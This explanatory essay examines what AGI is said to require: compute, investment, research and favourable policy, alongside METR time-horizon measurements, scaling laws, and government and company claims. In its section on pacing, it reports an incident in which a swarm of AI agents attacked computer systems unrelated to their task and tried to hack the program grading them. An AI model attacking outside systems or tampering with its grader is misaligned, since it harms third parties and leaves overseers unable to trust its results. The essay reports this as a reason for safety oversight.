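# What artificial general intelligence is said to require: computing power, investment, research and favourable conditions

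## What AGI means and how a precondition can be tested

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. "General" distinguishes it from AI that does one job, such as reading X-rays or playing chess. AGI was long a speculative idea, but *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, describes it as a concrete target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organisations.

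Governments and AI companies commonly say that reaching AGI will take very large amounts of computing power, sustained investment, continued research and conditions that favour innovation. Some of these may be true preconditions, without which AGI would not arrive, while others may only bring it sooner or help one country reach it first. Telling them apart requires knowing what a speaker means by AGI and how companies build the models that may lead to it.

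### Definitions of AGI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) describes it more loosely as AI capable of "tackling highly complex and diverse tasks, matching human capabilities". Genewein and colleagues place "human-level" AGI on a continuum of machine intelligence, below superintelligence, which is a system more capable than large organisations of people.

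These definitions lead to different lists of preconditions. OpenAI's standard is the more demanding because a system must outperform people with little supervision. It also counts work by its economic value, and much valuable work, such as nursing, building and driving, is physical. Read literally, the charter may make capable robots, and the factories to produce them, preconditions of AGI. Genewein and colleagues concentrate on cognitive work and leave robotics and legal and regulatory limits out of their forecasts. The Commission's phrase sets no condition on autonomy or cost, so one very expensive demonstration might satisfy it.

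A fourth, stranger test is based on profit. Hanna and Bender (2025) recount in *The Myth of AGI* that Microsoft and OpenAI agreed, in a document that later leaked, to define AGI by whether the system could generate $100 billion in profit. This definition makes customers, low operating costs and permission to sell preconditions for AGI, whatever the system can do. A system that could do any job would fail the test if it were never put to use outside the laboratory, while a narrower product might pass through enormous sales.

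Hanna and Bender take this variety as a sign that AGI refers to no particular technology, and that people define it to suit their own economic arrangements. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes new company principles that give AGI less prominence than OpenAI's 2018 charter did. Hanna and Bender's criticism is strong against a claim like "AGI requires more chips" that leaves AGI undefined, because no result could prove the claim wrong. It is much weaker against a claim that comes with a fixed definition or concerns a measurable level of ability.

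### Where AI stands in December 2026

A widely used measure of that kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out the method. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The shortest take a person a second or so. One of 56 minutes asks for a program that converts data from one format to another, and one of eight hours asks for a large speed-up of a tool that simulates trades. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its results:

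P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person takes, h is the model's time horizon, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. By this method, GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months.

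It has since grown faster. In March 2025, the best models could finish tasks that take a person about an hour. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that take people far longer. Values above 16 hours were unreliable on the earlier set, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that length doubles about every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The human times for the new set are mostly estimates, so the work-week figure is not exactly comparable with the one for March 2025.

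A horizon of a work week describes how hard a task is, not how long a model works alone, and models usually finish several times faster than people do. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. In METR's example, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of a little over two hours always succeeded at about a third of tasks close to that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times also come from people new to the work. Outside contractors whom Kwa and colleagues asked to make repairs to METR's own software took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it.

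Models' time horizons are shorter on everyday work, which is messier than METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark extrapolations with figures that OpenAI and Google published about tasks inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. The size of the gap is uncertain because Naam reconstructed the benchmark side from a different index instead of using METR's measurements. Models also fell short on work that calls for judgment. Faisal reports that METR asked models to design evaluations it could use in its research, and its staff found none good enough. The best model was borderline, though, while a year earlier every model had been clearly below the bar.

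How close models are to AGI therefore also depends on the definition. They are much closer if AGI means skill at well-specified problems on a computer than if it means the ability to do most paid work.

### How companies make a frontier model

A frontier model is among the most capable AI models of its time. It starts as a neural network, a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the model predicts, piece by piece, what comes next in a vast amount of text and other data. The training program compares the predictions with what actually comes next and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the errors. After trillions of predictions, the model can continue a text on almost any subject and has acquired grammar, facts and some ability to reason.

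Compute is the computing work used to build or run AI, and also the chips that do it. Engineers count this work in FLOP, where one FLOP is an arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is six FLOP per parameter for each piece of text. By this rule, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion pieces of text takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 6 followed by 24 zeros.

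In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks that a program or a person can score, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or code that has to pass tests, and training makes the steps behind high-scoring attempts more likely. Inference follows, when the finished model answers questions and carries out tasks. A company can spend more here too, by letting the model write out intermediate steps before its final answer. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) credit this technique with particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. They find that improvements increasingly come from work after pretraining, though more compute in pretraining still helps.

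"More compute" can therefore refer to different uses. Training compute produces one model, research compute runs a laboratory's experiments, and inference compute serves users. A company can move many of its chips between these uses, so a count of its chips is a poor guide to how much compute any single model received. The amount of inference compute needed again depends on the definition of AGI, since making a $100 billion profit would require serving a huge number of customers and a laboratory demonstration would not.

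### Effective compute

Two companies with the same chips can end up with very different models, because one of them has better methods or better data. Researchers express this as algorithmic efficiency: how little training compute a given capability takes. Multiplying it by the compute itself gives effective compute:

E = A × C

C is the training compute in FLOP, and A is algorithmic efficiency relative to a starting year. Suppose 2024 methods needed 10²⁵ FLOP to reach a certain test score, and newer methods need a quarter of that. Relative to 2024, A is then 4, so a new run that uses 10²⁵ FLOP is equivalent to a run of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP with 2024 methods.

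Investment affects the C term in this formula. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute chips deliver per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, and spending on chips about 2.5-fold. Multiplying these by a cautious threefold yearly gain in efficiency gives 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which they round down to tenfold growth in effective compute per year.

Some better methods bring a larger benefit in bigger training runs (a scale-dependent improvement). In those cases A has no single value, because it changes with C. The formula is also only bookkeeping, so it doesn't show how much ability a given E produces. Researchers study that with scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction errors to its size, data and training compute. Some compute is trivially necessary, because E is zero without it. But the formula doesn't make any particular amount necessary, since a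 large enough A would make up for any shortfall in C. Whether A can rise that far, and how soon, is an empirical question.

### Four different claims

People who call something a requirement for AGI may be making any of four claims. The table applies them to compute, but the same claims can equally be made about money, talent or permissive rules.

| Claim | What it means for compute | What would count against it |
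|---|---|---|
| AGI needs it at all | No method could produce AGI with less than a certain amount | A single AGI, or a convincing design for one, below that amount |
| AGI needs it by a given date | With less, AGI would not arrive by, say, 2030 | Better methods that cover the shortfall in time |
| A developer needs it to be first | Whoever has less will lose to whoever has more | A developer with far fewer chips that takes the lead |
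| It is enough by itself | With enough compute, AGI follows without anything else | Much more compute and little gain in ability |

Whether AGI needs a given sum of money depends on the date. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years. A claim that AGI "needs" $1 billion of computing could therefore be true in 2026 but false in 2032, when a small firm might be able to pay for the same workload.

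Whether a developer is first depends on how it compares with the others. If every developer lost half its chips overnight, AGI might come later, but their order could stay the same. The Commission writes that facilities with more than 100,000 advanced AI processors are "essential for Europe to compete globally", which could be true even if AGI needed no such facilities. In the same passage, it makes a claim about the technology, writing that the pursuit of frontier models "still requires vast amounts of computing and data capacity". Evidence for one of these claims is not automatically evidence for the other. Similarly, OpenAI writes in its charter that it must be at the cutting edge to deal effectively with AGI's impact on society. This is a reason for OpenAI to be a leading developer, but it does not show that AGI depends on OpenAI.

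Few things are enough on their own to produce AGI. The claim is more often that compute, known methods, data and skilled people would be enough together, though critics of current methods doubt even that.

How the parts of a bundle fit together matters as much as which parts it contains. For a bakery that wants to sell more bread, kneading by hand and using a mixer are substitutes, because more of one reduces the need for the other. Flour and an oven are complements, because extra flour is useless without an oven. Many real cases lie in between. A second baker helps a lot while the oven is half empty but hardly at all once it is full.

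Better methods and more compute are substitutes in a single training run, as E = A × C implies. They may still be complements in research, because researchers find better methods by running experiments, which use chips. Much of the disagreement about AGI's requirements is about whether this is so. A developer short of chips can make up for it with better methods only if it has enough chips to discover them or can copy them from somebody else.

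### What kinds of evidence there are

Nobody can test a precondition of AGI directly before a system meets the chosen definition. Until then, researchers have to extrapolate from evidence about more capable AI in general.

Trends are the most common kind of evidence, and they mainly help to estimate when AGI might arrive. Their main weakness is that chips, spending and efficiency have all grown exponentially for a decade, so a chart of rising ability cannot by itself show which of them was responsible, or whether ability would have stalled without one of them. Ability is also hard to measure. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that no measure of AI ability has equal steps, unlike the Celsius scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, shows the problem in METR's data. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models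 than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

The growth rate of the time horizon seems more certain than its level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) propagated the uncertainty in the human times through METR's calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. It is therefore fairly safe to say that task length doubles every few months, but not that AI becomes twice as capable in that time.

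Unlike trends, controlled experiments can separate causes. A researcher trains several models that differ only in compute, or gives an old method and a new one the same compute, and compares the results. This is the best way to find out how far one input can replace another. But hardly anyone can afford to repeat a frontier training run with one thing changed, so most of these experiments are small, and they understate the value of methods whose benefit grows with scale.

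Comparing developers is the most direct way to test the claim about being first. If a company with far fewer chips draws level with the leader, a large stock of chips was not decisive, at least at that moment. But there are only a handful of such companies, and they also differ in staff, data, money and much else. A follower can also copy published methods or train its model on the leader's outputs, in which case its low spending on compute partly depends on the leader's high spending. Secrecy makes these comparisons harder. The evaluator METR had unusual access to the AI company Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

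Some researchers instead build mathematical models of research itself, in which people, compute and AI agents together produce better methods. They can use such a model to estimate what might happen in 2030 with half the chips, a situation for which no data exist. The answer depends heavily on how easily one input can replace another, and also on what happens once AI speeds up AI research. Genewein and colleagues explain that this loop could in principle make the growth rate itself keep rising, but that shortages would normally bend such growth into an S-shaped curve. The point at which shortages would begin to slow growth is unknown, so modellers have to guess, and much the same equations can produce fast or slow progress depending on the guess.

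## What governments and companies say AGI requires, and why they want it

Few official documents on AI distinguish what AGI itself requires from what a country or company needs to reach it first. The governments and companies that publish them usually want something concrete, such as chips, capital or quicker permits, and cite AGI as one of several reasons.

### What governments ask for

In 2023 the Beijing Municipal Government set out one of the earliest lists, with 21 measures to promote what the English translation calls the AGI sector. Three concern compute, three data, five models, six applications and four supervision. The city would use commercial cloud companies' machines, build public computing centres and manage the different systems through one platform. It would also assemble Chinese-language text for pretraining and set up a crowdsourcing service for labelling data. The stated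 aim is "innovation-based, rational, and sustainable growth" of the sector. Supervision would be "inclusive and prudential", which roughly means tolerating new products while checking their risks. Officials would keep in regular contact with companies and help them through the security assessments and algorithm filings, which Chinese law would still require.

The Chinese term in the title, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". Most of the contents fit "general-purpose AI" better. The six measures on applications cover government services, medicine, research, finance, driving and city management, and they would make little sense for a technology that did not yet exist. Only the eleventh measure covers much longer-term research, into theories of AGI, general agents, robots and brain-inspired systems. The document is therefore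 weak evidence that Beijing was racing to match human abilities in 2023. It specifies no amount of compute and does not imply that AGI depends on the city's help.

The European Commission is more explicit. In its April 2025 action plan, it expects the next generation of frontier models to bring a leap towards AGI, and says that leading this wave "requires significantly greater computing power, and data". At the time, Europe's best public supercomputers for AI had up to 25,000 advanced processors. Each of the planned "gigafactories", data centres for developing and training very large models, would have more than 100,000. The Commission hopes to raise €20 billion in public and private money for up to five of them, or about €4 billion each. It adds that progress towards AGI "also requires facilitating the scale-up of companies", and suggests that publicly backed investment funds could help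 attract the substantial capital involved.

The Commission uses the word "requires" in both passages but does not explain why the threshold is 100,000 processors. In the same section, it acknowledges that better training techniques have made models more efficient. It wants to lead for the sake of competitiveness, democratic values, cultural diversity and strategic autonomy, meaning less dependence on foreign suppliers. Nearly all of these would be reasons to build European data centres even if AGI were never built. The Commission also counts the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, among Europe's strengths, because one set of rules keeps the market from fragmenting and makes people more willing to trust AI. It wants to make compliance easier, especially for small companies.

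In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, recommended that the United States race to AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. It defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in all cognitive domains. Under the plan, Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Defense Department would give supplies for AI its highest priority rating. The commission's reason was security. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, argued that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. Helberg was also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the American military.

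The comparison with the Manhattan Project makes the case for public money look stronger than it is. Anyone could tell whether a bomb had exploded, but AGI has no agreed test, so Congress could not easily know when such a programme had succeeded or whether to stop paying for it. The government was also the bomb's only buyer, whereas private companies were already spending heavily on AI when the commission wrote. To show that AGI needed public contracts, the commission would have had to show what those companies could not do without them.

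The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has a different goal, "global dominance" in AI. Officials grouped their measures under innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. They promised to remove rules that slow companies down, speed up permits for data centres and expand the electricity supply. These are conditions for winning a race against China, and the administration did not present them as requirements for AGI.

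On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The new term takes over the existing legal definition of AI, and the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft another definition for Congress, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). The existing definition is broad enough to cover a spam filter, which is far from what researchers call superintelligence. An American official who now writes that super intelligence needs more power stations may therefore mean any kind of AI.

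British ministers have argued for more computing power mainly as a way to increase growth and improve public services. In January 2025 the government accepted the recommendations of its AI Opportunities Action Plan, which included at least a twentyfold increase in public computing capacity for AI research by 2030, and special zones with faster planning approval for data centres. The prime minister at the time, Keir Starmer, wanted Britain to make AI as well as buy it. The plan makes most sense as support for universities and start-ups, because Britain's public capacity started so small that even a twentyfold increase would leave it small next to what the largest American companies own.

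### What companies say, and what they stand to gain

OpenAI has said it needs large amounts of capital to pursue AGI. In December 2024 it explained why it wanted to change its corporate structure, in which a nonprofit controlled a business that capped investors' returns. It wrote that the hundreds of billions of dollars large companies were putting into AI showed what its mission would take, and that investors at this scale wanted ordinary shares. Its claim about AGI supported a change that would benefit OpenAI and its investors.

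In his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If he is right, intelligence rises by the same amount each time those resources grow tenfold. He also estimated that the price of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, so whoever reaches that level first would bear most of the enormous expense.

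In March 2025, OpenAI also told the White House that the AI race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could train on whatever data they liked while American companies could not rely on fair use, an exception in US copyright law. This claim is about who wins the race, and OpenAI had an immediate interest in it because newspapers and authors were suing the company for training on their work.

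Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has come closest to calling the known ingredients sufficient. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (Patel, 2026), he discussed his "Big Blob of Compute" hypothesis from 2017, which holds that seven factors matter most. They include raw compute, the quantity and quality of data, the length of training, and a training objective that keeps producing improvement as the run grows, but not a new theory of intelligence. Amodei expected "a country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years and was almost certain of it by 2035. A month earlier, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), he had written that the formula for powerful AI is so simple that such systems almost emerge by themselves from the right combination of data and computation. Anthropic raises money to buy these ingredients, and investors are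 more likely to provide it if they believe that nothing else is missing.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, argued in December 2025 that developers must scale current systems as far as possible, because these systems will be at least a key component of AGI and might be all of it. But he thought AGI would more likely also require one or two further breakthroughs, and he described his laboratory's effort as about half scaling and half innovation. Google designs its own AI chips and can fund much of its research from advertising, so it has less need than OpenAI to persuade outside investors that money alone is enough to reach AGI.

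Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, announced in July 2025 that the company would invest hundreds of billions of dollars in compute to build superintelligence. That September, he said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw a greater risk in building too slowly and being unprepared if superintelligence came early. Spending this much to be among the first makes sense even for someone who is unsure how much compute the technology needs. Meta can also use the same machines to choose the posts and advertisements on Facebook and Instagram.

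Companies that sell or finance hardware have given the most striking numbers. Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI runs on, so any rise in demand for computation brings it customers. In March 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told an audience of developers that AI would need easily 100 times more computation than people had expected a year earlier, because of models that reason step by step. He was describing inference compute for AI in general, not estimating what AGI would require.

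In October 2024 Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, predicted a superintelligence 10,000 times as clever as a human brain by 2035. He estimated that it would take 200 million chips, 400 gigawatts of electric power and $9 trillion of investment. That is $45,000 and two kilowatts per chip, close to what a leading AI chip and its share of a data centre cost and consumed in 2024. The estimate therefore seems to allow for little improvement in chips or methods over the following decade. SoftBank owns most of Arm, a chip designer, and has invested heavily in OpenAI and in Stargate, a plan to build data centres for OpenAI.

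### The reasons for wanting AGI

The economic argument is that software can be copied, so if machines could do most paid work, companies could add workers as fast as they could add chips, and output would no longer depend on how many people there are. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, expects AI to speed up growth greatly and to create "a world of abundance". Son promised a "golden age" when he announced Stargate beside Trump in January 2025. This is a reason to use capable AI widely, but it isn't a reason for any particular country to be first, since a latecomer can buy the same services. The argument also doesn't settle who would receive the gains. Hanna and Bender quote the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who expects AI to "crash wages" while goods become almost free. They also describe Altman's idea of "universal basic compute", under which everyone would own a small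 share of access to AGI. People who live on wages would need something like this to benefit much from such growth.

Medicine provides the most direct argument for speed. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Hassabis has made a similar prediction. If they are right, each year of delay means many avoidable deaths. But the argument assumes that lack of knowledge holds cures back, when clinical trials and access to treatment also take years. It also assumes that the work requires AGI rather than narrower systems that help scientists design drugs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei tends to assert the great benefits of AI instead of arguing for them.

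The argument is weaker still for problems that people already know how to solve. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, has defended AI's energy use by arguing that people are not organised to solve climate change and that AGI has the best chance of solving it. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large AI companies, replied in 2025 that the obstacle is a lack of political will, international cooperation and material support for people who lose their homes. A very capable machine might invent cheaper clean energy technology, but governments and companies would still have to build it.

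Governments find the security argument for AGI the most persuasive. AGI could design weapons, break into computer systems and plan operations, so a state that had it alone might dominate the others. The strength of the case for speed depends on how long a lead lasts, since an advantage of a few months may be too short to use. The argument also depends on the state being able to control what it has built. If a government rushes an AI system it cannot control into service, that system becomes a danger in addition to the threat from other states.

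Many people who worry about AI still build it because they expect a rival to do so anyway. They reason that AGI is possible and somebody will develop it, so one developer's restraint would only change who gets there first. They think it is better for that to be a careful developer, or a democracy, and conclude that the careful developer should have the chips, money and freedom to stay ahead. Amodei argues similarly that not building AI "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he reasoned that authoritarian countries would carry on even if every company in the democracies stopped, because AI is so valuable and no mechanism exists to enforce an agreement.

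The argument depends heavily on its second step, which is plausible for a small developer, whose withdrawal would hardly be noticed, but less plausible for the leading ones. Rivals copy their methods, race to match their products and cite their progress when raising money. If every leading developer reasons this way, each helps to create the race it takes as given. The argument also doesn't establish that AGI needs large resources. If anything, it is strongest if AGI is fairly easy to build. If AGI does require chips and capital that only a few countries have, those countries could more easily agree to slow down and check on each other, and a rival's success would be less certain.

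### AGI as a justification for resources and light rules

AI Now thinks that these arguments mainly serve the people who make them. It writes that AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over everything else and excuses present harms by promising future solutions. It describes a loop in which the promise that AGI is near keeps investors paying for data centres, large data centres favour the few companies that already control compute, data and access to customers, and those companies then promise that AGI is near. Governments also gain an excuse not to address the harms AI already causes. AI Now says that both the Biden and Trump administrations used investment, executive power and regulatory inaction to push American companies ahead.

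Warnings about extinction have much the same effect, according to AI Now, because they also portray AI as immensely powerful and encourage the idea of an arms race with China. AI Now cites the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s as a precedent. The Reagan administration spent about a billion dollars on this programme to advance AI, partly out of fear of Japan. AI Now considers it a failure even by its own standards, and draws a lesson from its reliance on more computing power and data instead of scientific breakthroughs.

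Hanna and Bender make the political charge more sharply, calling AGI a means for technology executives to avoid accountability while they collect private capital and public money, and a cover for abandoning the current social contract. Their examples are Stargate and a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the House of Representatives passed in a bill in 2025. The Senate voted 99 to 1 soon afterwards to remove the ban from the bill, so even if the promise of AGI helped the ban pass the House, it was not enough to make it law.

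The criticism gives good reason to discount claims from companies that benefit when people believe them. Nvidia would gain from a general belief that AGI needs more chips whether or not the belief is true, so Huang's word adds little to the measurements. The same caution applies to any company that is raising money. But a motive does not make a claim false, and AI Now's essay contains few measurements of its own on whether more compute produces more capable models. Its description of current AI as shallow is also outdated now that models can finish tasks that take a skilled person a week. Its concern about concentrated power still holds, because if AI works as well as its developers hope, it matters even more that a handful of companies own the machines it runs on.

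Some companies have also asked for more regulation than governments wanted to impose, which counts against the view that AGI talk is only a way to avoid regulation. In June 2026, Amodei called for binding rules modelled on those of the US aviation regulator, with technical testing for frontier models. Critics can answer that a large company can afford such tests more easily than a small competitor can. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of trying to capture its regulators. The suspicion is reasonable, but it is hard to test if both opposing and supporting rules count as evidence of self-interest. The contents of a proposed rule, and who would have to pay for it, are better evidence of a company's motives.

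### The calls for pacing and the White House's answer

By the summer of 2026, people inside the leading laboratories were asking to slow down. A letter signed by 1,134 of their employees in July asked the US government to build the means to pace development, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist said in early September that no laboratory had solved alignment, the problem of making AI pursue what its developers intend, well enough to keep scaling at full speed. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces Altman's reply from the same day, in which he agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, agreed too. The four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's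 most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. It does not mean halting training. He gives two reasons for pacing. One is that AI progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, chiefly because AI was helping to build its successors. The other is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including some at the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

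He opposed a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about such dangers. Studying them for this purpose, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models can teach researchers a great deal, so he now thinks even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan begins with evaluators who work inside each company and have access like that of employees. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Such coordination between competitors could break competition law, so Amodei asked Washington for an exemption. Altman welcomed federal standards but thought OpenAI could act on safety without waiting for a law or an exemption, as ABC News' *AI rivals found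 rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. A ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest to reach, and a speed limit on self-improving AI would be the hardest.

This last step is hard to reconcile with Amodei's argument in January that authoritarian countries would carry on. He answers that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage, much as Cold War treaties capped the number of missiles but left each side its deterrent. The comparison holds only if each side can verify what the other is doing, which Amodei concedes is difficult.

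Pacing adds time for safety work to the usual list of conditions. AGI could exist without it, but Amodei thinks people need that time if they are to benefit from AGI. The proposal also seems to reflect a judgement that progress will not soon stall for lack of chips, money or ideas, since a developer who expected it to stall would have little reason to ask for a slower pace.

It is unclear whether the companies will slow down. ABC News lists rivalry at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from Trump among the obstacles, and notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, although OpenAI had postponed its offering beyond 2026. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the rest of the industry was also divided. In November, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (ABC News, 2026)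 reported an outside finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. At the end of that month, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he also disclosed a delay in training. The delay is a concrete step, though a small one compared with the doubled rate of development.

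Trump answered the first calls within a day or so. He told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it there, because "whoever wins with AI wins". He said guardrails were possible, but complained that "negative forces" were raising things that would not happen. Stanciuc observes that the companies whose leaders Trump was dismissing build most of the frontier models America relies on in its race with China. Trump also did not address Amodei's argument that a coordinated slowdown could preserve the American lead.

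A fuller official response followed on 29 September, the day of the "super intelligence" order, when Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a safety accord (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should monitor the models' capabilities and alignment, including the risk that a model breaks into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, an independent outside auditor should assess it again, and an independent board committee should oversee both.

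The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and thought that AI companies should police themselves, though the text allows that some of the measures may eventually become law. Its outside auditors resemble Amodei's evaluators, but the accord does not promise them the access an employee has. It also does not limit how fast companies can develop AI. The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) reports that the meeting also dealt with the energy and data centres needed to train future models. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that Trump backed building more data centres. The White House thus accepted some of the companies' proposals on oversight and kept its view that America needs to build quickly to win.

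### Who claims which condition

In the table, "required" refers to the technology itself and "needed to win" to the speaker's place in the race, while "helpful" claims neither.

| Who | Condition | How strong the claim is | What the speaker stands to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing Municipal Government | Compute, data, research, early uses, supportive supervision | Helpful | A larger local industry |
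| European Commission | Far more compute and data, capital for growing companies | Required, and needed to win | Investment in Europe, less dependence on foreign suppliers |
| US–China Economic and Security Review Commission | Government contracts and priority supplies | Needed to win | A military lead for the US, and contracts for AI companies |
| Trump administration | Data centres, electricity, few binding rules | Needed to win | Economic and military advantage over China |
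| UK government | Public compute, faster planning approval | Helpful | Growth and a domestic AI industry |
| OpenAI | Very large capital and compute | Required | Investment on ordinary terms |
| OpenAI | Freedom to train on copyrighted works | Needed to win | A defence against lawsuits |
| Anthropic | Compute, data, long training, a scalable objective | Required, and close to sufficient | Investment in its models |
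| Google DeepMind | Maximum scaling, probably with one or two breakthroughs | Required, but scaling alone probably not sufficient | Support for its research and its own chips |
| Meta | Hundreds of billions of dollars of compute | Needed to win | An early position in a new market |
| Nvidia | Far more inference compute | Required for AI that reasons, with no figure for AGI | Sales of chips |
| SoftBank | $9 trillion, 200 million chips, 400 gigawatts | Required for superintelligence | Returns on Arm, OpenAI and Stargate |

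## How training compute becomes capability

The claim that AGI requires vast amounts of compute rests mainly on scaling laws. When developers train a larger model on more text, its prediction errors fall by an amount they can forecast from much smaller models, which makes an expensive training run less risky. But nobody defines AGI by prediction errors, and these errors are much less closely related to a model's abilities than to the compute used to train it.

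### The scaling law

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. In pretraining, it gives a probability to every token that could come next. Engineers score these predictions by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next, then averaging the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). This average is the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in seven would have a loss of ln 7, about 1.95, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

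The best-known scaling law relates this loss to the size of the model and the amount of text:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the predicted loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because most sentences can continue in more than one way. A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size, and B/D^β the extra loss from limited text. The constants A and B set how large these two terms are, while the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. (E and A have nothing to do with the E and A in the formula for effective compute. Researchers happen to use the same letters.)

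Training a model takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token (two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction), so total training compute is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A developer with a fixed C has to choose between a larger model and more text.

A 2024 refit of the formula gives E = 1.8172, A = 482.0, B = 2,085.4, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The earlier model, with 100 billion parameters (N) and 10 trillion training tokens (D), needs 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its limited size adds 482.0 / (10¹¹)^0.3478 = 0.072 to the loss, and limited text adds 2,085.4 / (10¹³)^0.3658 = 0.037. With ten times more compute, the developer can make both N and D about 3.16 times larger, since 3.16 × 3.16 is about 10.

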